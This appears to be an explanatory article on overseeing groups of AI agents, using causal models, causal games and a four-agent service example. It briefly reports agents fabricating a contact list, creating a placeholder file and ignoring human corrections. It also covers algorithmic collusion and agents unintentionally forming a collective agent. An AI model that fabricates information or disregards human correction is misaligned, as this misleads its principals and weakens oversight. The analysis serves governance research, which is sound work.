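# Overseeing populations of AI agents: causal models, aggregate governance and the attribution of harm

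## Why checking each agent is not enough

The oversight of AI agent populations is a branch of AI safety and governance that deals with what AI agents do in groups. An AI agent is a system that repeatedly plans, acts through tools and observes the result. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Firms use them to write software, process insurance claims, answer customers and set prices, and one firm's agents are beginning to act on another's. A group of agents can cause harm even when every agent in it passes its own checks. Whoever is responsible for the group, whether a regulator, a marketplace operator or a firm with hundreds of agents, therefore needs methods for overseeing it as a whole. These methods come mostly from causal modelling, game theory, market regulation and liability law.

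### Agents, principals and populations

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report to the Australian government, counts a system as an agent if it runs in a repeating loop, which excludes a system that answers one prompt and stops. Inside the loop, the language model plans, and the software around it, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and returns the results. Each running copy of a design is a separate agent with its own context, so a firm that starts fifty copies of a customer-service agent has fifty agents to oversee.

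An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not one party runs them all. Agents can affect one another through messages, structured calls between programs, or files in a shared folder. Reid and colleagues describe a case involving a shared file from mid-2025, in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look it up. Sonnet found no list and created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

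An agent population is broader than a team of this sort. It consists of all the agents acting in a shared environment, such as a market or a platform. They may never have exchanged anything, and there may be no list of them.

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026. They report that deliberate coordination between agents is still rare outside coding, and that customer-facing agents mostly have narrow tasks and strict limits. Much of the evidence about groups of agents therefore comes from simulations and from older, simpler algorithms. *Norms at a Price* (2026) describes an exception, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an improvised message board.

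### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of agents by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable and whether they have the same objective.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues produced it by giving two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, extra training in different driving rules. One copy learned the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian convention of pulling to the left. The trained pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with two for the models without this training, even though each trained model correctly followed the rules it had learned.

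Conflict arises between agents whose objectives differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues count as conflict any outcome in which some agent could do better without another doing worse, which includes an exhausted fishery as well as a war. Their main evidence is GovSim, a simulation in which Piatti and colleagues had groups of language models share a lake, a pasture and a limited tolerance for pollution. Of the 15 models tried, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is surely out of date, but agents that share a resource still have an incentive to take a little more than their share.

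Collusion is cooperation between agents that were meant to compete, and it usually harms a third party. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose afterwards in markets with more than one station. Hammond and colleagues, citing the study's 2020 version, give the rise as 28% in markets with two stations. Reid and colleagues, citing the 2024 version, give roughly 36% for markets with two or three. The algorithms had no explicit communication channel and were far simpler than language models.

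Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, because these arise from the agents' objectives, and greater skill can make them worse. That seems right at least for pricing, where a more capable agent should be quicker to find the price that its rival will match.

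### Four agents and one service

Suppose four firms each run one agent, and all four agents send requests to the same online service, such as a database of freight prices. Each agent sends either 20 or 40 requests a second. If the total exceeds 100, the service fails and nobody gets an answer.

| Agents that send 40 | Total requests a second | Service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | works |
| 1 | 100 | works, at its limit |
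| 2 | 120 | fails |
| 3 | 140 | fails |
| 4 | 160 | fails |

The operator allows each agent 40 requests a second. An inspector who tests the four agents one at a time passes them all, since a single agent at that rate leaves 60 requests a second to spare. Together, the four send 160 requests a second, which exceeds the capacity of 100.

A stricter rule for each agent fixes this only while the number of agents stays the same. At 20 each, four agents send 80 and five send exactly 100, but a sixth brings the service down. Whether 20 is a safe rate depends on how many agents there are, so testing one agent cannot settle it. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an organisation gives a team of agents a daily pool of credit for an outside service. Every agent spends freely because doing so helps its own task, and the pool runs out well before the reset, which stalls all the agents,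 including those that spent little.

In Hammond and colleagues' scheme, the total of 160 is a conflict, since all four firms would do better at 80. If one firm owned all four agents and gave them a single common goal, the same 160 would be miscoordination. If the agents were instead rival sellers and the numbers were goods offered for sale, an understanding to hold back at 20 each would be collusion. The same restraint would protect the database but be an offence in the market, and we can't tell the two cases apart from the figures alone.

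*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a general version of the inspector's problem. It calls an agent safe in isolation if it is safe on every input when running alone. A property is compositional if a system has it whenever each of its agents does. The paper constructs pairs of agents that are safe in isolation but unsafe together, so safety is not compositional. This proves that such pairs exist but does not show how often real agents are unsafe together. The paper also notes that a system examined as a whole is a bigger agent, so the results for single agents apply to it. However, a check that has to follow up to N steps for one agent may have to follow N⁴ steps for a system of four.

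The same reasoning applies to beliefs. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes agents that would not spread misinformation independently but can together produce a cascade that amplifies false beliefs. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a plain-language summary of the Gradient Institute's report, calls the set of risks "entirely new" in one place but says in another that none of the failure modes is new. The second statement is more accurate, since people overfished shared waters long before software existed. Agents make such failures faster and larger, and leave people fewer chances to step in.

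### What a log cannot settle

To choose a better rule, the operator has to know what each candidate rule would change. A structural causal model serves this purpose. It is a set of variables, with an equation for each that says how its causes produce it. For the four agents, one such model has three steps:

- each agent sends 40 requests a second if the hour is busy, and 20 if it is quiet;
- the total is the sum of the four rates;
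- the service fails if the total exceeds 100.

The equations run in one direction only. Algebra would let the operator compute agent 1's rate by subtracting the other three from the total, but as a causal claim that is false: if the operator discards half of all requests at the gateway, the total that reaches the service falls, and agent 1 goes on sending 40. (Reid and colleagues also speak of a causal model. Theirs is a diagram that leads from risk factors to failures and consequences, with places marked for controls, and it has no equations.)

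In an intervention, we set a variable, or the rule that produces it, from outside and trace the effects. To represent a cap on agent 1, we replace the equation for its rate with "20" and leave the other equations unchanged.

In the operator's logs, agent 1 sends 40 in every busy hour, when the service fails, and 20 in every quiet hour, when the service works. According to the model, an operator who capped agent 1 at 20 because of this perfect correlation would not prevent the failures. In a busy hour the other three agents would still send 120, bringing the total to 140, which is too many. The busy hour is a common cause of agent 1's higher rate and of the failure, which it causes through all four agents.

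Suppose instead that agent 1 belongs to the market leader, and that the other three firms have told their agents to match its rate. The logs are the same, with all four agents at 40 in busy hours and 20 in quiet ones. But capping agent 1 now lowers the other three agents' rates too, so the total falls to 80 and the failures end. The two models fit the same logs but predict opposite effects from the same cap, so collecting more of the same logs cannot show which model is right. Time stamps might help if the three followers always moved a moment after agent 1, but three agents that were slow to respond to the same busy hour would produce the same pattern. The direct test is to cap agent 1 for a day and watch what the others do.

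Common causes are likely to be frequent among AI agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents' decisions can be correlated because of a shared cause or process, even if the agents never communicate. One such cause may be what the models have learned in common. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The agents of four firms that have never been in contact could therefore speed up together.

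A counterfactual states what would have happened in a single past case if something had been different. Suppose that on a busy Tuesday afternoon all four agents sent 40 and the service went down. To work out whether it would have stayed up if agent 1 had sent 20, we keep what the records establish about that afternoon, change agent 1's rate, and recompute the rest. If the busy hour determines all four agents' rates, the other three still send 40, the total is 140, and the service still fails. If the others copy agent 1, they also send 20, the total is 80, and the service stays up. A question about an intervention, by contrast, covers all future hours, and its answer is often an average. A cap might prevent one failure in ten, but we could not tell from that average whether it would have prevented Tuesday's.

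Both calculations assume that the agents keep following the same equations, but firms can give their agents new instructions when a rule changes. Game theory analyzes such choices using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. All four agents at 40 is an equilibrium, because an agent that drops to 20 on its own leaves the total at 140, so the service stays down and the agent gains nothing. A state that is bad for every firm can therefore persist without any agreement to maintain it. Any other equilibria in the example depend on what each firm earns from a request and loses in an outage.

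### Who can see and who can act

A correct model is of little use to someone who can neither observe nor change its variables. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. The tier depends on where a firm chooses to put its agents, so the same four agents, with the same code, could fall into any of the three.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It can read all the logs, rewrite any agent's instructions, withdraw permissions and shut agents down. An organisation that owned all four agents in the example would give one of them 40 and the others 20 each, using exactly the service's capacity. But agents act faster than its reviewers can read, and the reasons for one decision may be spread across several agents' logs. A firm can also wrongly assume it is in this tier. If a customer chatting with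 the firm's agent is also using an agent, the system includes an agent the firm does not control.

Federated governance begins when several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The participants may write the rules themselves, or a marketplace may set them as terms of entry. The four-agent example fits this setting, and each party sees only part of what happens. Firm 1 sees its own agent send 40, as the rule permits, but almost nothing of the other three. The operator sees the total of 160 but not the instructions behind it. Firm 1 can rewrite only its own agent. The operator cannot rewrite any agent, but it can change the limit for everyone, and the agreement can oblige the firms to disclose how they configure their agents, test them jointly and keep signed records. Reid and colleagues doubt that goodwill could replace such rules, arguing that a firm that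 restrains its agent soon falls behind firms that do not. The boundaries between firms also make mistakes harder to undo, because a firm cannot reverse a purchase or a data transfer on its own once it has reached another firm.

In open environments, nobody governs the whole system. An overseer sees only its own agents and whatever the public infrastructure displays. It may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or whether the other party is an agent at all. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. Limiting each agent does little when one principal can appear to be a hundred. If the four agents queried a public website that required no accounts, the site's owner could slow or block traffic but could not divide capacity among firms it cannot identify.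 A firm in an open environment can restrict its own agent to a few tools and narrow goals, or it can adopt voluntary standards and look for others that do the same, which Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance. They report that the identity registers and reputation systems needed for the second option are largely immature.

### Predicting, limiting, attributing

Oversight of a population consists of three tasks, each of which needs different information. The operator can predict what the four agents will do under a new rule only if it knows how their request rates respond to the rule and to one another. Limiting the agents requires a measurement of their total rate and a way to act on it. An operator that rejects every request above 100 a second can keep the service up without knowing why the agents sent so many. Attributing a harm afterwards requires detailed records of the particular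 failure and counterfactuals about it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, which lists research the foundation wants to fund, also separates detection, attribution and control, and calls for methods that still work when the overseer sees only part of the system.

Succeeding at one task does not ensure success at the others. The operator can turn away excess traffic but cannot predict what the firms will do next, and they may well open second accounts. A complete record of Tuesday's outage can establish that all four agents sent 40, but if the busy hour was the cause, each firm can correctly reply that the service would have failed even if its own agent had sent 20.

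## Causal games: modelling agents that respond to one another

The structural causal model of the four agents cannot show how firms rewrite their agents' rules in response to a new limit or to one another. A causal game is a causal model in which some variables are decisions of agents with their own goals. The modeller states what each agent wants and what it can see, then works out the agent's rules from these, so the rules can change when the circumstances do. Causal games extend the multi-agent influence diagram, a way of drawing games that Daphne Koller and Brian Milch published in 2003.

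### Decisions, chance and payoffs

A multi-agent influence diagram is a graph with three types of node. A decision node is a choice that one agent makes. A chance node is a variable that no agent chooses, such as whether the hour is busy. A utility node is one agent's payoff. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that that node's value depends on the node where the arrow starts. The arrows into a decision node show which variables the agent sees before it chooses.

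Chance and utility nodes come with probabilities for their values, given the values of the nodes that point to them. Decision nodes come without any. The agent supplies them in the form of a decision rule, which gives each action a probability in every situation that the agent can observe. An agent's strategy consists of all its decision rules. Once every agent has a strategy, the probability of a complete course of events is a product with one factor for each node:

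P(all values) = [product over chance and utility nodes of P(value given its parents)] × [product over decisions of P(action given what the agent saw)]

Each agent's expected payoff follows from these probabilities, and the expected payoffs determine which sets of strategies are Nash equilibria.

For the four agents in a busy hour, the diagram has four decision nodes, one for each agent's request rate. All four point to the total, and the total points to the state of the service. Each agent's payoff depends on its own rate and on whether the service fails. The decision nodes have no arrows between them, because each agent chooses without seeing the others' rates. Suppose that sending 40 earns a firm 4, that sending 20 earns it 2, and that an outage costs every firm 3. (The outage comes late enough in the hour that a firm keeps what it has already earned.)

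| Other agents that send 40 | Payoff from sending 40 | Payoff from sending 20 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| one | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| two | 1 | −1 | 40 |
| three | 1 | −1 | 40 |

When exactly one other agent sends 40, the service fails only if this agent also sends 40, so it does better to send less. When two or three others send 40, the service fails whatever this agent does, so it does better to send 40 and earn the 4. The game therefore has two kinds of pure equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. In the first kind, exactly one agent sends 40, the total is 100 and the service works. There are four of these, one for each agent that could send 40. In the second kind, all four agents send 40 and the service fails. The firms earn a total of 10 in each equilibrium of the first kind and 4 in the second.

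The agents' information matters as much as their payoffs. Suppose they choose one after another, and each sees the rates already chosen. The last agent sends 20 if it sees exactly one 40, and otherwise sends 40. The agents before it, expecting this, do best by following the same rule. So the first agent sends 40, the others send 20, and the service works. All four sending 40 is now an equilibrium only if the agents ignore what they see. Game theorists usually discard such equilibria because they depend on choices that an agent would not want to make when the time came. The operator has only added arrows to the graph, without changing capacity or payoffs.

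### Strategies as part of the diagram

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends influence diagrams to show how agents arrive at their strategies. It pairs every node with a second node, called its mechanism. The mechanism of a chance or utility node holds the probabilities that govern it, and the mechanism of a decision node holds the agent's decision rule. Arrows between mechanisms show what an agent takes into account when choosing a rule. If agent 1's best rule depends on how much an outage lowers its payoff, an arrow runs from the mechanism of its payoff to the mechanism of its decision.

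A rationality relation then specifies, for each decision, the rules that the agent might adopt given the other mechanisms. The usual choice is best response, which allows any rule that maximises the agent's expected payoff against the others' rules. Several rules may qualify, since an agent can be indifferent between them. When every agent's rule satisfies its relation at once, the strategies form a rational outcome. If the agents play best responses and each makes a single decision, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria.

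Arrows between mechanisms can form loops, unlike the arrows in an ordinary structural causal model such as the one used for the four agents. Agent 1's best rate depends on agent 2's rule, and agent 2's best rate depends on agent 1's. A game can therefore have several rational outcomes, or none. The loops also break the usual assumption in causal modelling that we can change one mechanism without changing the others. If the operator changes agent 1's rule and the other firms find out, the other three agents' rules may change too.

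Even without numbers, the graph shows some of this structure. Koller and Milch devised a graphical test for whether the rule used at one decision can affect which rule is best at another, and Hammond and colleagues extend it to cover the effects of payoffs and chance events. An overseer can use the test to list the agents whose strategies might shift after a given change. In the four-agent game, the list always includes every agent, because each agent's best rate depends on all the others' rates. The list could be much shorter in a marketplace where most agents never deal with one another.

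### Questions with several answers

If a game has several equilibria, a question about it may have a different answer in each. We can ask whether the service works in every equilibrium, whether it works in at least one, or how bad the worst one is. If we have some basis for assigning probabilities to the equilibria, we can also average over them.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market that the economist Michael Spence described in 1973. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system has information about the worker's education but not their temperament. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. There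 are three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, nobody goes to university, and the worker's expected payoff is 5. In the second, everybody goes, and the expected payoff is 3.5. In the third, half of the hard-working people and none of the lazy ones go, and the expected payoff is 4.

If we observe that the worker went to university, we can rule out the equilibria in which nobody goes. We then predict that the worker's expected payoff is 3.5 or 4.

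If somebody forces the worker to go to university without the hiring system's designers knowing, the hiring rule stays the same, and the worker's expected payoff lies between −1.5 and 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. The low figure comes from equilibria in which nobody goes to university and the system rejects graduates. That rule had not lowered the firm's payoff, because no graduates applied.

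Finally, suppose a public lottery sends half of all workers to university, and the firm knows this. A degree no longer carries information about temperament, so the firm does best by hiring everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25.

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if the agents know of it when they choose their strategies, and post-policy if they cannot adapt their strategies to it. We calculate the effect of a pre-policy intervention by altering the game and then solving it, and that of a post-policy intervention by solving the game and then altering the result. The distinction depends on what the agents know, regardless of when the intervention occurs.

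### A secret hold and an announced one

Suppose the four agents are in the bad equilibrium, all at 40, and the operator holds agents 1 and 2 at 20 without telling anyone. Agents 3 and 4 keep sending 40, so the total is 120 and the service still fails. The firms behind agents 1 and 2 are now worse off, with a payoff of −1 each instead of 1.

If the operator announces the same hold, agents 3 and 4 face a new game. Each does best by sending 40 if the other sends 20, and 20 if the other sends 40. In both pure equilibria, exactly one of them sends 40, so the total is 100 and the service works. The held firms earn 2 each, more than in the bad equilibrium.

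| Agents held at 20 | Hold kept secret, starting from all at 40 | Hold announced, pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| one | 140, fails | 100, works; or 140, fails |
| two | 120, fails | 100, works |
| three | 100, works | 100, works |

The announcement works because it gives agent 3 a reason to hold back. Sending less achieves nothing while the other three agents send 40, but it can keep the service up once two of them have publicly dropped to 20. Holding only one agent is not enough, because the other three can all stay at 40 and none of them can prevent the outage alone. Holding three keeps the total at or below 100 whatever the fourth does, whether or not the agents know about the hold. In this example, the announcement lets the operator hold two agents instead of three.

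But agents 3 and 4 would each prefer to be the one sending 40, and the game doesn't determine which of them does. Besides its two pure equilibria, the game has a mixed one, in which each agent sends 40 with probability 2/3. Either rate then gives an agent an expected payoff of 2, so neither gains by changing. Both send 40 in 4/9 of busy hours, so the service still fails about 44% of the time. An operator could probably avoid this by naming the agent allowed to send 40, although the game would still have the mixed equilibrium.

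Whether a secret hold on two agents prevents outages also depends on which equilibrium the agents start in. If they had been in an equilibrium with a single agent at 40, the same hold would have left a total of 80 or 100, depending on whether it included that agent. Here we can identify the equilibrium from the logs, which record all the rates.

The difference between known and unknown interventions also matters for real rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed to ban home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones, and expected customers to benefit. Hammond and colleagues modelled the ban as a pre-policy intervention on two insurers, using market data from 2013 to 2018. In their model, 28% of customers never switch, and switching costs the rest £38. Before the ban, both insurers charge new customers £206, which is their cost, and existing customers £244. After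 the ban, one insurer charges everybody £288 and the other charges everybody £250. The average customer's benefit, which is the value of the policy minus its price, falls from £52 to about £23, because the insurers earn more from customers who never switch than from competing for the rest. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, the price settles at £224 and the benefit rises to £72. Hammond and colleagues call the model highly simplified, so it is poor evidence about British insurance, but it shows how a rule can hurt the people it was meant to help once firms adapt to it.

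The answer to a counterfactual also depends on what the agents know. Would the service have stayed up on Tuesday, when all four agents sent 40, if the operator had held agents 1 and 2? If the hold had been secret, agents 3 and 4 would have kept their strategies, the total would have been 120, and the service would not have stayed up. If the operator had announced the hold, we have to decide how much of Tuesday's behaviour carries over. Hammond and colleagues mostly recompute every strategy, which is simple but can discard evidence. They also describe an alternative that keeps any strategy the change could not have affected. In this case, agents 3 and 4 choose again under both methods, and the service stays up in every pure equilibrium.

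Counterfactual questions are harder to answer when agents randomise. An equilibrium specifies how often an agent sends 40 but not how it turns a random draw into a choice, and infinitely many procedures would give the same frequencies. These procedures can give different counterfactual answers, so the modeller has to assume a particular procedure. The assumption matters for any method that grades an agent's responsibility by what would have happened if it had acted differently.

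### Telling some agents and not others

In practice, some firms will read the operator's notice and others will miss it. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, allow each agent to know of any subset of the changes. They prove that any intervention is a combination of four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. They also prove that any pattern of knowledge can be turned into an ordered list of changes, with each agent choosing its strategy at the point in the list that matches what it knows. At each of these points, their algorithm finds an equilibrium, fixes the strategies of the agents who will learn nothing further, and applies the next changes.

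Suppose the operator holds agents 1 and 2 and tells only agent 3, so agent 4 keeps sending 40. If agent 3 knows that agent 4 hasn't been told, it expects a payoff of 1 from sending 40, which causes an outage, and 2 from sending 20. It sends 20, and the total is 100. No mixed equilibrium remains, because only one agent is making a new choice. Telling one agent therefore works more reliably than telling both, at least until agent 4's firm finds out.

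The result changes if agent 3 wrongly believes that agent 4 has also heard. It may then send 40, expecting agent 4 to give way, and the service fails at 120. Mishra and colleagues give a similar example based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob each get two years in prison if both betray the other, and one year if neither does. If only one betrays, that one goes free and the other gets five years. Somebody tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if neither betrays. Alice now sees two equilibria, while Bob still sees one and betrays her. If Alice chooses at random between betraying and not betraying, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5, even though the only change was a reward for cooperating.

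This example seems to conflict with the algorithm. If the algorithm first fixes Bob's betrayal and then lets Alice respond to it, she should betray him too, and the total should stay at 4. In the example, Alice assumes that Bob knows what she knows, whereas under the algorithm she responds to what Bob will really do. An overseer that informs only some firms has to decide which of these is closer to the truth, so it needs a model of what each firm believes about the others' knowledge.

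Agents can use announcements as well. In another of the paper's games, a leader earns 2 in the only equilibrium. If it publicly commits to an action that looks worse, the follower changes its reply and the leader earns 3. If the leader keeps the commitment secret, the follower's reply stays the same and the leader earns 1 according to the paper's payoffs, although the text gives 2. A firm in the four-agent example could announce that its agent will always send 40, in the hope that the other three will send less.

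Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any of this on a large example. Their algorithm also picks one equilibrium at random when there are several, so a single run gives only one of the possible answers.

### What the operator has to know

The good result of the announced hold depends on the payoffs. If a firm loses less than 2 from an outage, sending 40 is always the better choice. Agents 3 and 4 would then both send 40 after the announcement, and the service would fail as it does under the secret hold. The operator can measure request rates, but usually only the firm knows its losses from an outage, and it may have reasons to misstate them. Hammond and colleagues also assume that all the agents know the game's payoffs and probabilities, and they note that dropping this assumption would complicate the method.

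The result also depends on how carefully the agents optimise. A rationality relation can describe an agent that accepts a strategy close to the best one. Suppose each agent keeps its strategy unless a change would gain it more than 1. Without a hold, the pure equilibria of the four-agent game stay the same. After the announced hold, however, agents 3 and 4 can both remain at 40 and the service fails again, because dropping to 20 would gain either of them exactly 1.

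Even when the payoffs and the form of rationality are right, the theory often allows several equilibria. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) includes a small game with eight Nash equilibria, in which one side decides what warning to send and the other decides whether to attack. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that theory alone does not predict which equilibrium will occur, and it studies focal points, which are equilibria that stand out for some reason outside the payoffs. "The agent with the lowest account number sends 40" could be one. But a focal point helps agents coordinate only if they all notice the same one, and the payoff table does not show what a language model will find salient.

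The modeller must also know who the players are. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) studies games in which a language model can instruct several roles at once, so the player is the model behind the roles. One game has ten roles and rewards groups of exactly four that choose the same number. A large model that controls five roles sends four of them to one number and the fifth to another, so that the group stays at four. Similarly, if firms 3 and 4 at the database take their instructions from one model that seeks the best joint result, it will have one agent send 40 and the other 20, and the mixed equilibrium will no longer be a concern. If the firms instead run separate copies of one model with the same prompt and little randomness, the copies may well make the same choice, in which case the total will be 80 or 120 but never 100.

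Computing time is a further limit. Four agents with two rates have 16 combinations of choices, but fifty have more than a million billion. When the agents are interchangeable, only the number of agents at 40 matters, so fifty agents give just 51 cases. This shortcut fails for real agents because they differ. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding even an approximate mixed equilibrium, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is intractable in general. Causal games can be quicker to solve than older tree-shaped models if the diagram splits into parts. Hammond and colleagues report a thousandfold speedup for nine agents, but their game was built from pairs of players who do not affect the other pairs. The four-agent game doesn't split, so it would be no quicker to solve as a causal game. For large populations, it is probably most practical to find a simpler causal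 model that treats whole groups as units.

### Whether language-model agents play near equilibrium

Some theory supports the assumption that agents will reach an equilibrium. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) builds on a result from the 1990s about players who learn from their opponents' moves and respond well to what they have learned. It argues that reasoning language models meet a weaker version of these conditions, and that their play in an endlessly repeated game therefore approaches a Nash equilibrium. The paper also describes experiments in which copies of models played five repeated games against each other. However, the proof concerns long-run play, and an operator may change the rules, or a firm may change its model, well before play gets close to equilibrium.

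Other experiments found play far from equilibrium. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) told agents to maximise their own payoff over several rounds and mentioned that the game was not zero-sum, so one side's gain need not be another's loss. In both games, the agents tended to maximise the total payoff instead of moving towards the Nash equilibrium. The two papers may conflict less than they seem to, because cooperation can itself be an equilibrium when a game repeats and players can punish a defector later. An operator who had calculated the equilibrium of a single hour would still mispredict how such agents behave.

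*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests thirteen models in one-shot games without communication. Each model's only information about the other players was that they were copies of the same model. In two-player games, two of the thirteen consistently did better than the Nash equilibrium and sometimes came close to the best joint result. Most of the open-weight models gained less, and their gains depended heavily on the type of game. Results were much worse in team games with four or more interchangeable agents, especially when there were many actions to choose from. The four-agent service is closer to these team games than to the two-player games.

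*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports the clearest failures, in a collective-risk dilemma. Each agent starts with 40 units and can pay into a common pot. If the pot misses its target, the agents lose their remaining units with probability p. When p is below one half, paying is not worthwhile and the only equilibrium is that nobody pays. When p is above one half, there are also equilibria that reach the target. The table gives the share of games in which a group of copies of one model did worse than the worst equilibrium.

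| Model | p above one half (40 games) | p below one half (50 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 80% |
| Grok 4.20 | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 100% |

At low risk, all five models mostly paid when they should have kept their money. At high risk, Qwen's groups typically paid and still missed the target, and Grok's paid more than they needed to. These are not their developers' strongest models, and stronger ones may do better. But the real outcome was often worse than the worst equilibrium, which undermines the cautious approach of calculating every equilibrium and preparing for the worst.

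Even a close match with equilibrium can mislead. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between the observed frequencies of the agents' actions and the nearest equilibrium, and warns that a distance near zero shows only that the frequencies are close to those of the equilibrium. For example, an agent that should choose heads or tails at random could instead alternate between them. Its frequencies would match the equilibrium, but an opponent who noticed the pattern could beat it every time.

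Together, these studies give an operator little reason to trust an untested equilibrium forecast for a group of language-model agents. The errors go in both directions, so a fixed safety margin won't correct them. Most of the experiments also have copies of one model play each other, while the agents of four firms may run on four different models.

### Using the model without equilibrium

Much of a causal game applies even if the agents do not play near equilibrium. The diagram still shows who sees what and who affects whom, and some of its conclusions hold for any strategies. In the job market example, once we know whether the worker went to university, we learn nothing more about the worker's temperament from the firm's decision to hire, because the hiring system did not see temperament.

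The operator can also predict the effects of secret interventions without assuming anything about the agents' goals, provided that it measures their strategies instead of deriving them. Suppose the logs show that agents 3 and 4 each send 40 in 90% of busy hours, independently of each other. If agents 1 and 2 are secretly set to 20, the service fails when agents 3 and 4 both send 40, which happens in 81% of busy hours.

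An announced intervention is harder to model, because the old logs cannot show how the agents will respond to an announcement they have never received. But a rationality relation can be any rule that links an agent's situation to the strategies it might adopt, so the operator could base it on experiment instead of assuming best response. The operator could ask the firms to run their agents in a copy of the service, announce the hold there a few hundred times, and put the observed responses into the causal model. The operator would have to repeat the test whenever a firm changed its agents' model or instructions.

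Where testing is impossible, the operator can look for an intervention that works however the agents respond. For example, holding three agents at 20 ensures that the total cannot exceed 100. However, this restricts one more agent than needed under the equilibrium analysis, and a fifth of the capacity goes unused in any hour when the fourth agent also sends 20.

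## When a group of agents behaves as one agent

When economists treat a firm as a single profit-maximiser and ignore its thousands of employees, they replace a detailed model with a simpler one. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use causal abstraction to define a collective agent. A group is a collective agent if we can predict its joint behaviour by treating it as the rational pursuit of one goal, which need not be the goal of any member. Their main concern is the safety risk that several simple AI systems might unintentionally form a larger agent with goals and capabilities that none of them has alone.

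### Agency as a rational response

The definition begins with a single agent. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. A decision belongs to an agent with a given utility function if, whatever the other mechanisms in the causal game are, the decision rule is one that an agent rationally pursuing that utility might adopt. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly take "rational" to mean choosing a best response.

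So far the definition excludes nothing, because a utility function can assign every outcome the same value. Every rule is then a best response, and even a stone counts as an agent. Such a model makes no false predictions because it makes none at all. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also require an agent to be non-trivial, meaning that it responds differently to the same observations under at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

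The requirement resembles an earlier definition. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. An installed thermostat would not adapt either. If the heater were altered to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the paper counts the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. The same distinction applies to the database. A script that sends 40 requests a second in every busy hour does not adapt, but the firm that rewrites the script each Monday does.

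### From many agents to one

To connect the detailed model to the simple one, the overseer needs two mappings. A value mapping translates outcomes, for example by adding four request rates into one total. An intervention mapping translates changes to the detailed model into changes to the simple model. The overseer can then predict the effect of a change in two ways: by solving the changed detailed model and simplifying the result, or by translating the change and solving the simple model. The abstraction is valid if both give the same answer for every change that the intervention mapping covers:

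P(τ(V) in the detailed model after change y) = P(V* in the simple model after change ω(y))

Here V stands for the detailed variables, V* for the simple ones, τ for the value mapping and ω for the intervention mapping. If there are several equilibria, the whole set must match between the two models. The condition also applies when there is no intervention, so the simple model must predict ordinary behaviour too.

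Suppose again that agents 2, 3 and 4 immediately copy agent 1's rate, and that firm 1 knows this. With the same payoffs as before, firm 1 gets a payoff of 1 if all four agents send 40 and 2 if they all send 20, so it chooses 20. The simple model contains one agent, which sets a common rate for the group and has firm 1's payoff.

| Change | Total in the four-agent model | Total in the one-agent model |
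|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 80 |
| outage cost cut from 3 to 1 | 160 | 160 |
| capacity raised from 100 to 160 | 160 | 160 |
| agent 1 held at 40 | 160 | 160 |

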